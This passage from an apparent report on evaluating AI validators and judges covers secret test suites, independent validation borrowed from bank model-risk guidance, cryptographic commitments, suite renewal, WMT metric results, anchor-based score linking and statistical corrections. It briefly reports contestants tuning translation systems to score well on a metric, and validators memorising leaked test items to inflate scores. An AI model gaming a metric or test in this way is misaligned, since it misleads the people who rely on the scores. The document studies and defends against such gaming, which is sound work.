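or 6.5%. So even the best possible result for secrecy would have missed the usual 5% standard of significance. Akhtar and colleagues compared the saturation index itself, which contains more information than this count, but four values still can't give a precise average. If the index varies between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 0.35 (an assumed figure), the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of about 0.35 either way, on a scale from 0 to 1. A considerable benefit from secrecy could easily have gone unnoticed.

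The index also does not measure inflation. Suppose the best validator on a suite of 3,000 items is right 78% of the time and the fifth-best 70%. The study's formula gives an index of 0.40. If leaked items then add 10 points to every score, the two validators appear to reach 88% and 80%, and the index falls to 0.27. The suite now looks less saturated, although all its scores are wrong. Conversely, a secret suite with accurate scores can look saturated if five developers have all learned to do the task well.

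None of the four private benchmarks tests validators. The study gives owners good reason not to expect secrecy to keep a suite difficult, but it provides little evidence on whether secrecy prevents gaming, which is the reason for adopting it.

### Independent validation in banks

Banks have had to decide who should test their models for much longer than AI developers have. They use statistical models to decide on loans and estimate losses, and a bank that trusts a bad model can lose a lot of money. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, their guidance on the subject.

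The guidance's main principle was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. According to the guidance, this requires incentives, competence and influence. An outside researcher who tests a reward model may have the incentives and competence but no influence over whether the developer fixes anything. A team inside the company may have the competence and influence but stand to lose a bonus if its findings delay the release.

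The guidance said that validation should generally be done by people who neither develop nor use the model and have no stake in the outcome. They could work for the same bank. Developers could do some of the validation if someone independent reviewed it critically. A small AI company could follow this rule without hiring an outside tester by giving the reference suite to a team whose pay and promotion don't depend on the validator's release.

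Banks were to validate a model before using it and again after any material change, and to review it at least once a year to check whether it still worked as intended. For an AI validator, a new generator should count as a material change even if nobody has changed the validator, because the validator's error rates may differ on the new outputs. A yearly review would be too infrequent for a company that replaces its generator every few months.

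Banks also had to validate the models they bought. If the seller kept the code secret, the bank was to rely more on testing how the model behaved. A company that uses another company's judge through an API is in much the same position and could likewise test the judge on its own cases.

The comparison is limited because a bank eventually learns which borrowers failed to repay and can check its model's predictions against what happened. Someone who tests a reward model often has only more human opinions to check it against. Independent testers can make sure the score is calculated honestly, but they can't correct the reference verdicts unless they examine those too.

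### What official guidance asks of testers

Official guidance on AI testing has focused on generators. NIST drafted practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models (AI 800-2) and invited public comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the aim as "voluntary adoption", so the draft would not require anyone to use secret items or an outside tester.

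NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July. It expressly leaves out how evaluators should build their own evaluations and how to interpret the results. So it doesn't cover how the owner of a validator suite should choose items, settle the verdicts or decide who may see them.

Developers who sign the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified outside evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions. This commitment concerns tests of generators, but an outside evaluator who grades the results automatically still depends on a validator. The validator's errors would affect an independent test just as much as one run by the developer.

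### Making a secret suite checkable

Critics of secret suites usually object that the owner may favour someone, and that nobody else can repeat the results or see the mistakes. The underlying problem, as Wohnig and colleagues write, is that private benchmarks "shift epistemic authority to the curator". Their proposal, PeerBench, is an early prototype of a shared testing platform, and several of its safeguards would also work for a single suite.

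One of these is a cryptographic commitment, which lets an owner prove later that the items haven't changed. It could work as follows.

1. The owner puts each item's prompt, responses and verdict in a file and adds a long random string.
2. A program computes a hash of each file, a short code that works like a fingerprint. Changing one comma in the file would give a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to the text.
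3. The owner publishes all the hashes before testing the first validator.
4. When the owner later reveals an item and its random string, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

The random string is necessary because a verdict is easy to guess. Without it, a provider that had logged the prompt and responses could compute the hash for each possible verdict and see which one matched.

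A commitment would stop an owner from quietly dropping items that a favoured validator had failed, but it wouldn't show that the verdicts are right or that nobody else has seen the items. To test the verdicts, Wohnig and colleagues propose revealing a subset of the items for others to check. The subset must be drawn at random after the owner has published the hashes, because an owner who could choose would pick the best items.

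A modest sample is enough to expose a careless owner. If 50 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong, a random sample of 60 items will include three of them on average and has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only 10 are wrong, that chance falls to 46%. The 60 revealed items are no longer secret, so each such check uses up 6% of the suite.

An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can read more of the items, and those items can still be used for testing afterwards. The most useful items to review are those on which all the leading validators disagree with the reference verdict. Some will be hard items that the validators get wrong, but mistakes like the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified would also show up among them. Readers of a public suite find such mistakes for free. For example, anyone can find the mistake in the RewardBench item by counting the Amazons.

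Access logs help with conflicts of interest. The owner records who opened which items, when, and for whom they were working, and publishes a summary that names everyone who paid for the suite. Truong and colleagues mention criticism of a benchmarking organisation that was slow to disclose funding from OpenAI. The organisation was Epoch AI. Its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, had secret problems and an outside tester, but OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set.

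A log covers only access through the owner's system, so it would miss an employee photographing a screen. A second custodian provides a partial check. The owner divides the items at random between two organisations, such as a university and a government agency, and each tests every validator on its own half. If each half has 1,000 items and a validator is right 85% of the time, its two scores should differ by less than 3.1 percentage points in 19 cases out of 20. A larger gap would suggest that items had leaked from the half with the higher score, but only a fairly large leak would be likely to produce one.

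If the first custodian closes, as NIST did in 2025, the second can also keep testing. To let outsiders confirm a result, the two could exchange the validator's software and a common set of items and check that they get identical verdicts. The common set could leak from either custodian, so it should be small and shouldn't count towards the published score.

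## Renewing a suite without losing comparability

Secrecy and outside testing slow the leakage of items, but a secret suite still ages, and each test through a provider's API exposes items to that provider. The suite's owner eventually has to replace items. The new ones may be harder or easier, so a score of 85% this year may not mean what 85% meant last year.

### Four kinds of refresh

| Kind of refresh | What it removes | What it leaves |
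|---|---|---|
| **Full replacement:** every item is new | Inflation from leaked items and repeated selection, outdated outputs, and saturation if the new items are harder | Regularities, if the owner builds the new items the old way. Old and new scores have no common scale |
| **Rolling addition:** some items are new in each round | The same problems, but gradually | Inflation and old outputs in the items that stay. The score's meaning shifts a little every round |
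| **Rotation of hidden subsets:** the owner writes a large bank of items and uses a different part each round | Most inflation from repeated selection and from items seen in earlier tests | Outdated outputs and verdicts, because the whole bank ages together, and regularities |
| **Replacement on a warning sign:** the owner acts when a measurement crosses a limit | The problem that the sign detects | Every problem that it can't detect |

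RewardBench 2 was a full replacement, and its scores can't be read on the original's scale.

Rolling addition works much better if the owner also removes old items. Suppose leaked items add 6 points to a validator's score on a suite of 1,200 items, the leaks are spread evenly over the suite, and no new items leak. If the owner replaces the 200 oldest items every month, the inflation falls by a point a month and is gone after six months. If the owner adds 200 items a month and removes none, the suite has 2,400 items after six months and the inflation is still 3 points.

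LiveBench, which tests generators, is the best-known rolling benchmark. In 2025 Wohnig and colleagues reported that it was updated monthly and that its questions became public after each evaluation. They credit it with showing that rolling updates slow leakage, but object that it depends on one team's willingness to keep updating it. Their proposal, PeerBench, would permanently retire a fixed fraction of questions from scoring in every round and release them for research. PeerBench might also discount results as they age. That would move stale results down a leaderboard, but the discounted scores would no longer estimate accuracy.

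Rotation needs a large stock of items at the start. If a bank lasts six yearly rounds, the outputs in the last subset will be five years old when developers first see them.

The industry consortium MLCommons runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for generators, with practice prompts for developers and hidden prompts for official results. If the owner splits the prompts at random, comparing a generator's scores on the two sets can expose overfitting, as on Kaggle, but not staleness, because both sets age at the same rate.

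### Setting the warning sign

An owner who waits for a warning sign saves money as long as the sign comes early enough. The saturation index is an obvious candidate, but its usual labels would trigger a refresh late. Akhtar and colleagues also give a plainer criterion, which treats the top models as statistically alike when the gap between first and fifth place is less than 1.96 standard errors. A gap of exactly that size gives an index of

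$$e^{-1.96^2} \approx 0.02$$

whereas "high" saturation starts at 0.7, where the gap is only 0.6 standard errors. An owner who waited for 0.7 would have been unable to separate the top five for some time. The plainer criterion is the better alarm, with the ordinary standard error in place of the discounted one.

Neither version detects leaked items or wrong verdicts, so the suite's owner needs other signs of them. In the SWE-bench audits, the sign was that strong models kept failing certain problems.

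### Corrections and version numbers

Sometimes the items are the right kind but contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, which tests generators. A correction like this is a small refresh, and it creates a new version whose scores shouldn't appear in the same column as the old ones.

The work a correction requires depends on what the owner changed. If only the reference verdicts changed, and the owner saved each validator's verdict on each item, a program can recalculate every past score in seconds. If a prompt or response changed, the validators have to judge that item again, and some older ones may no longer be available.

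Recalculating scores can change a ranking a great deal. Suppose two validators both score 94% on a suite of 1,000 paired items, and the owner then finds that 60 of the suite's verdicts are the wrong way round. The first validator had disagreed with 50 of those verdicts and agreed with 10, so its score rises to 98%. The second had agreed with 50 and disagreed with 10, so its score falls to 90%. If the owner publishes the corrected suite without recalculating, readers will still see both validators at 94%, although they differ by eight percentage points on the corrected verdicts.

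### WMT's yearly replacement

Machine translation researchers have the longest experience of replacing a whole suite. Every year the WMT conference holds a contest for translation systems, people rate the translations, and the organisers use the ratings to test automatic metrics. The texts, translations and ratings are new each year, so the organisers test the metrics on the mistakes that current systems make.

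*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, which covered 48 metrics and 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair. The previous round's main analysis covered three pairs. The organisers used a program to predict which source texts would be hard to translate, and chose those. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports on the translation contest itself.

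The organisers score metrics in two ways. The system-level score measures how well a metric agrees with people about which of two translation systems is better and how clear the difference is. A metric with no useful information gets about 0.5. The passage-level score measures how often a metric ranks two translations of the same passage in the same order as people do.

| Metric | System level | System level, without tuned translation systems | Passage level |
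|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 (compares meaning with a human translation) | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.558 |
| chrF (counts letter sequences shared with a human translation) | 0.789 | 0.786 | 0.554 |
| COMET22 (trained on earlier human ratings) | 0.709 | 0.770 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 (trained on earlier human ratings) | 0.711 | 0.756 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 (language-model judge) | 0.849 | 0.840 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 (language-model judge) | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.352 |

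*Averages over the 14 language pairs with human reference translations.*

The ranking surprised the organisers. Trained metrics had done best in recent years, but in 2025 YiSi-1, chrF and a similar metric called BERTScore took the top places at passage level. chrF dates from 2015 and involves no learning. Language-model judges led at system level but did poorly on single passages.

Lavie and colleagues suggest several causes, including harder and longer texts, fewer passages per language and a wider range of languages and translation quality. They ruled out the possibility that the newer statistic favoured simple metrics, because repeating the system-level analysis with an older one hardly changed the results.

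The third column of the table suggests a further cause. Some contestants had tuned their translation systems to score well on a metric, often a version of COMET. When the organisers left these systems out, COMET22's score rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and it trailed chrF by only 0.016 instead of 0.080. This looks like overoptimisation in practice, and it was found only because people rated fresh outputs.

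The evidence is somewhat ambiguous. The metric that gained most from the change (0.112) was a sentinel that uses only the translation, and probably nobody tuned a system to score well on it. It may share COMET22's weaknesses because it was trained on similar ratings, but the remaining translation systems may also have been easier to rank.

In the new outputs, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, a failure that older rounds would have missed. People gave these translations very low ratings. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric detected disastrous translations, using F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. For English to Serbian, a second human rater scored 86%, the best metric 74%, COMET22 42% and chrF 17%.

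### A better score or an easier round?

The next round, WMT26, covers 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, according to the organisers' page (2026). Translators used to write the reference translations from scratch, but these are now either corrected machine translations or synthetically generated.

The rating method is also new. In 2025 most raters marked errors and then moved a slider on which 66% meant "good" and 100% meant "perfect". *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) defines the new method, in which raters see several translations of a document together and score each in steps of five. On the new scale, 65 to 80% means "good" and 85% or more means "very good".

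*Hy-MT3* (2026), a paper that introduces its own evaluator, quotes the organisers' results for eight of the language pairs. Language-model evaluators were clearly ahead of chrF and COMET22, and the best system-level score was 0.924, compared with 0.849 the year before. The languages, the references, the raters' instructions and the passage-level statistic all changed between the two rounds, so the published scores can't establish that metrics improved by 0.075 in a year or that chrF's earlier success was a fluke, though either may be true.

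The change also matters to developers who calibrated their metrics on old ratings. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes an entry for a new task in which metrics sort translations by whether they contain errors. The only ratings available for setting the required cut-off came from the old method. Garland and Berger therefore chose a design whose results varied little with the exact cut-off, even if another design had a higher peak score on the 2025 data. This is a sensible way to prepare for a test whose next version nobody has seen, and a permanent suite would not have encouraged it.

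### Linking two versions with anchor items

School examiners face the same problem every year, and they usually solve it by putting some of the same questions in both years' papers. These shared questions are called anchors. Because they don't change, a change in the score on them has to come from whoever is taking the test.

Suppose an owner replaces most of a suite but keeps some items as anchors.

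| | Anchors | Other items |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's validator on the old suite | 90% | 90% |
| This year's validator on the new suite | 85% | 80% |

The score has fallen by 5 points on the anchors and by 10 points on the rest of the suite. The new validator is therefore about 5 points worse than the old one, and the other 5 points of the drop come from the fresh items being harder. To report this year's results on last year's scale, the owner would add 5 points to scores on the fresh items.

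Adding a fixed number of points fails near the ceiling, since a validator with 97% on the fresh items would get 102%. Examiners avoid this by working with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

$$L(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

An increase from 80% to 85% is a gain of 0.35 on the log-odds scale. The same gain raises a validator that scores 97% on the fresh items to 97.9%.

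A link also needs more anchors than one might expect. With 200 anchors, a validator's score could fall by 5 points because it newly fails 20 items and newly passes 10. The margin of error on that fall is about 5.3 points either way, so the validator may not have become worse. With 800 anchors and the same proportions, the margin is 2.7 points.

The anchors, the items kept from the old suite, must resemble the rest of the suite in subject and difficulty, and their verdicts must still be correct. Even then, they contain old outputs. If developers trained this year's validator on mistakes typical of new generators, it may have improved on the fresh items but not on the anchors. Using the anchors to link the two suites' scores would then wrongly attribute that improvement to easier items.

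Owners of validator suites can run last year's validator, unchanged, on the new suite, which school examiners can't do with last year's students. If the validator scored 90% on the old suite and scores 85% on the new items, the new items are 5 points harder for it, and the owner can measure this without reusing old items as anchors. WMT in effect does this by including the metrics BLEU, chrF and COMET22 year after year.

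This works for open-weight validators but often fails for those behind an API, because providers withdraw old models. It also fails if last year's 90% was inflated. A validator that had memorised some of the old items would lose points on the new ones, and its owner would wrongly conclude that the suite had become harder. Using several old validators from different developers reduces this risk.

### When the anchors leak

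Leaked anchors do more damage than other leaked items, because they distort the scores of validators that never saw them.

Suppose the anchors in the example have leaked, and the new validator has memorised half of those it would otherwise fail. It now scores 92.5% on the anchors instead of 85%, and still scores 80% on the fresh items. Because 92.5% is 2.5 points above last year's 90%, the owner concludes that the validator has improved, when it is actually 5 points worse.

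The gap between anchors and fresh items is now 12.5 points, so the owner thinks the fresh items are harder than they are and adds 12.5 points to every validator's score. An honest validator that scores 80% on the fresh items therefore gets 92.5% on the old scale instead of 85%.

The owner can detect the leak by comparing the gap across validators. The gap should be about 5 points for validators that never saw the anchors, and it will be larger for one that memorised them. If all the leading validators trained on the same leaked data, only older ones can show the true gap, so the owner should calculate the link from validators that predate any likely leak.

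Items from old public rounds make poor anchors because newer systems may have been trained on them. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska et al., 2025), for example, describes systems trained on public WMT data from the previous decade. This is legitimate and sensible, but it means that the WMT organisers can't use a passage from 2021 to compare MetricX-25 with its predecessors.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues at Kaggle, 2025), which is about testing generators, proposes a stricter rule. Test data should be considered leaked as soon as anyone has shared it online or sent it to a model over a network. Taken literally, the rule forbids anchors for any validator behind an API, because the first test would spoil them for the second. A workable compromise is to record which providers have received each anchor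 and to calculate the link only from validators that testers can run on their own computers.

### How many fresh items a check needs

An owner can often find out whether an approved validator has become less accurate by checking it against fresh human verdicts on a small random sample of current outputs, without rebuilding the suite.

Suppose the validator's accuracy was 95%, measured on so many items that it is practically certain, and the owner wants to know if it has fallen to 90%. The conventional aim is an 80% chance of detecting such a fall (the power of the check) with a 5% risk of error if nothing has changed. The number of items is

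$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05} + 0.84\sqrt{0.90 \times 0.10}}{0.95 - 0.90}\right)^2 \approx 185$$

The owner would expect about 9 errors from an unchanged validator and could raise an alarm at 15 or more. A validator that is still 95% accurate would trigger the alarm about one time in 20, and one that is 90% accurate would trigger it about five times in six.

If the old accuracy is itself an estimate from a sample, both samples contribute noise. With two samples of equal size, each needs

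$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.10)}{(0.95 - 0.90)^2} \approx 430$$

The numbers rise quickly for smaller changes.

| Fall in accuracy | Old accuracy known | Both accuracies estimated |
|---|---|---|
| From 95% to 85% | about 55 | about 140 per suite |
| From 95% to 90% | about 185 | about 430 per suite |
| From 95% to 93% | about 1,030 | about 2,210 per suite |

These figures are for overall accuracy. An owner who cares most about wrong acceptances needs 185 *incorrect* outputs to detect the same fall in specificity. If one output in five is incorrect, finding that many means grading about 925 outputs.

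Frequent checks also produce false alarms. With a monthly check and an alarm at 15 errors, an unchanged validator has a 43% chance of triggering at least one alarm within a year. It is therefore sensible to respond to a first alarm by drawing a second sample rather than building a new suite.

### Correcting error rates with fresh verdicts

The same fresh verdicts can repair the figures that a validator produces. Solving Lee and colleagues' formula for the true share of correct outputs, $\theta$, gives

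$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where $p$ is the share that the validator accepts, $q_1$ its sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator. If the validator accepts 78% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the true share is 80%.

Now suppose only 70% of a new generator's outputs are correct, and its mistakes are more convincing, so the validator's specificity falls to 40%. The validator accepts 81% of the outputs. An owner who corrects that figure using the old error rates gets 85% and reports an improvement of 5 points, although quality has dropped by 10. The corrected figure is further from the true 70% than the raw 81% was.

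To fix this, the owner draws 200 of the new generator's outputs at random and has people judge them. Suppose the people accept 140 of the 200 and the validator accepts 162. The validator accepts 22 too many, or 11 percentage points. If it accepts 81% of a further 10,000 outputs, the corrected estimate of the share people would accept is 81 − 11 = 70%. This subtraction is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a group of methods that combine many machine verdicts with a few human ones.

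Machine verdicts make an estimate from a small human sample more precise only when they are already fairly accurate, and this validator is too weak to help. The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 7 points, while the 200 human verdicts alone would have given 70% with a margin of about 6. If the validator had disagreed with people on only 5% of the outputs, the corrected estimate's margin would have been about 3 points.

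*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to give more accurate estimates from small samples. It estimates the generator's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the human verdicts make plausible. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all cases alike. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately brought the reduction to about 30% at best. The gains were largest when human verdicts were scarce. The method introduces some bias whenever the true error rates fall outside the plausible range.

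All these methods share Lee and colleagues' first assumption, that the human-judged outputs are a fair sample of the rest. This assumption fails if the owner reuses last year's verdicts for this year's model, or if people judge only the cases that looked suspicious. The Rogan-Gladen formula also magnifies errors when a validator is barely better than chance. With sensitivity and specificity both at 55%, the divisor is 0.1, so an error of 2 percentage points in $p$ becomes an error of 20 percentage points in the result.

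No correction changes the validator's individual verdicts either, so a company can report its generator's quality accurately and still train the generator on every mistake the validator makes.

### A renewal procedure

This procedure suits a company that has approved one or more validators for its own use. The owner of a public suite could also follow it, using larger samples. No study has tested the whole procedure, so each step includes a note on what supports it.

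1. **Appoint one owner.** This person decides on changes, and their pay doesn't depend on any validator's score. *Judgement, supported by long practice in banking.*
2. **Number every version and save every verdict.** The owner then can recalculate old scores after a correction. *Judgement.*
3. **Keep an exposure log.** For each item, record when someone wrote it, which generator produced the outputs, who has read it and which providers have received it. *The need for a log rests on evidence of leakage, mostly from ordinary benchmarks. The format is judgement.*
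4. **Check each approved validator whenever the generator changes, and at least every quarter.** Draw 185 current outputs at random and get human verdicts without showing the graders what the validator decided. *The sample size follows from arithmetic, and evidence from deepfake detectors supports checking against new generators. The quarterly minimum is judgement.*
5. **Set the warning thresholds in advance.** Examples are 15 errors in 185, a gap between the top validators of less than 1.96 standard errors, or a validator whose lead on the anchors over the fresh items is 5 points larger than other validators'. After a warning, repeat the measurement before acting on it. *The error rates of the first two follow from statistics. What counts as too large a loss is judgement.*
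6. **Write new items from current outputs, and have graders rejudge some old ones.** At least two people settle each verdict separately. *A small study of changing criteria supports rejudging. The number of graders is judgement.*
7. **Link the versions.** Keep several hundred hidden anchors and run at least three frozen validators on both versions. *The method rests on statistics. Evidence that it works for AI validators is lacking.*
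8. **Re-test every approved validator on the new version.** Withdraw approval from any that falls below the standard, even if it passed the old suite. *The changed rankings at WMT show that an old result may not carry over. The standard is judgement.*
9. **Retire items by rule.** Remove an item from scoring once it has become public, its verdict no longer holds or its outputs come from generators that nobody uses. Retire the whole version when most of the best validators' remaining failures turn out to be wrong verdicts. *Judgement, informed by the SWE-bench audits.*

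The owner can hand steps 4 and 8 to an independent custodian without changing the rest.

### Cost, labelling errors and lost trend lines

Human ratings for a large public round are expensive. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 rating tasks and 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 WMT contest, covering 48 systems. Even so, the organisers removed English to Korean from the test of metrics because they couldn't get human ratings for it. A single company's check is much smaller. If two people each spend five minutes on each of 185 outputs, the work takes about 31 hours in total.

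In 2025, WMT saved effort by having people rate only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently. This works well for ranking systems, since they can't be ranked on texts they translate identically, but it is a bad way to measure a validator's error rates because the rated texts are no longer a random sample.

New verdicts will include some mistakes. If people get 2% of two-way verdicts wrong, a validator that is right 95% of the time scores 93.2%, and the chance of a false alarm in the 185-item check rises from about 5% to more than 25%. The owner should have a third person settle every item on which the validator and the verdict disagree, and also review a random sample of the agreements. Reviewing only the disagreements would correct the mistakes that lower the validator's score but miss those that raise it.

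New items can also contain clues to their own answers. Sculley and colleagues describe a Kaggle contest where participants had to find artificial signals hidden in real radio-telescope data. The organisers had matched the averages carefully, but their program stored the artificial signals with lower numerical precision than the real data, and this tiny difference was enough to identify them. The files' timestamps also revealed the answers, because the organisers had processed the data class by class. Running a sentinel that is given only such incidental features would be an easy test before release.

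Losing trend lines matters, though less than it seems to. Sculley and colleagues argue that evaluators who must choose between reproducible and robust tests should choose robust ones, and that a repeatable procedure should replace the fixed benchmark. The example of WMT shows that a repeatable procedure isn't enough to give a trend, because the organisers keep improving it. An owner who wants a trend should change the items and the rating method in different rounds, or have people rate part of one round by both methods.

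### Items written by machines

Having a language model write the new items would cut costs, and it works well for some purposes. A program can reliably produce a response that breaks a rule about length or forbidden letters. Using a model works less well when it has to supply mistakes that other models overlook, or judge such mistakes.

Garland and Berger needed test cases for translations into Northern Sámi, a language neither of them speaks. They took 1,000 passages and automatically added random punctuation errors, missing or extra words, and stray pieces of the source text. They say the result is far from a real test set. A validator could learn to spot all these faults and still miss a fluent mistranslation.

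Shared blind spots are harder to notice because they raise the score. Suppose a language model writes 1,000 items and decides the verdicts, and in 50 of them it approves an answer with a subtle mistake. A validator built on the same model approves the same 50 answers and gets credit for each. If it is also right about 930 of the other items, it scores 98% on the suite, but its true accuracy is 93%. A validator that catches all 50 mistakes and does equally well on the other items scores only 93%.

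Filtering by machine carries a similar risk. In 2025, the WMT organisers used automatic metrics to decide which translation systems people should rate, and the metrics did not flag the systems that had used the wrong language or script. Human raters caught these failures, but if metrics had also supplied the verdicts, those translations would have counted as acceptable. An owner can let models draft prompts and propose responses, but people or a reliable program should decide the verdicts. Some of the items should also come from real use, where no model has chosen which mistakes to include.
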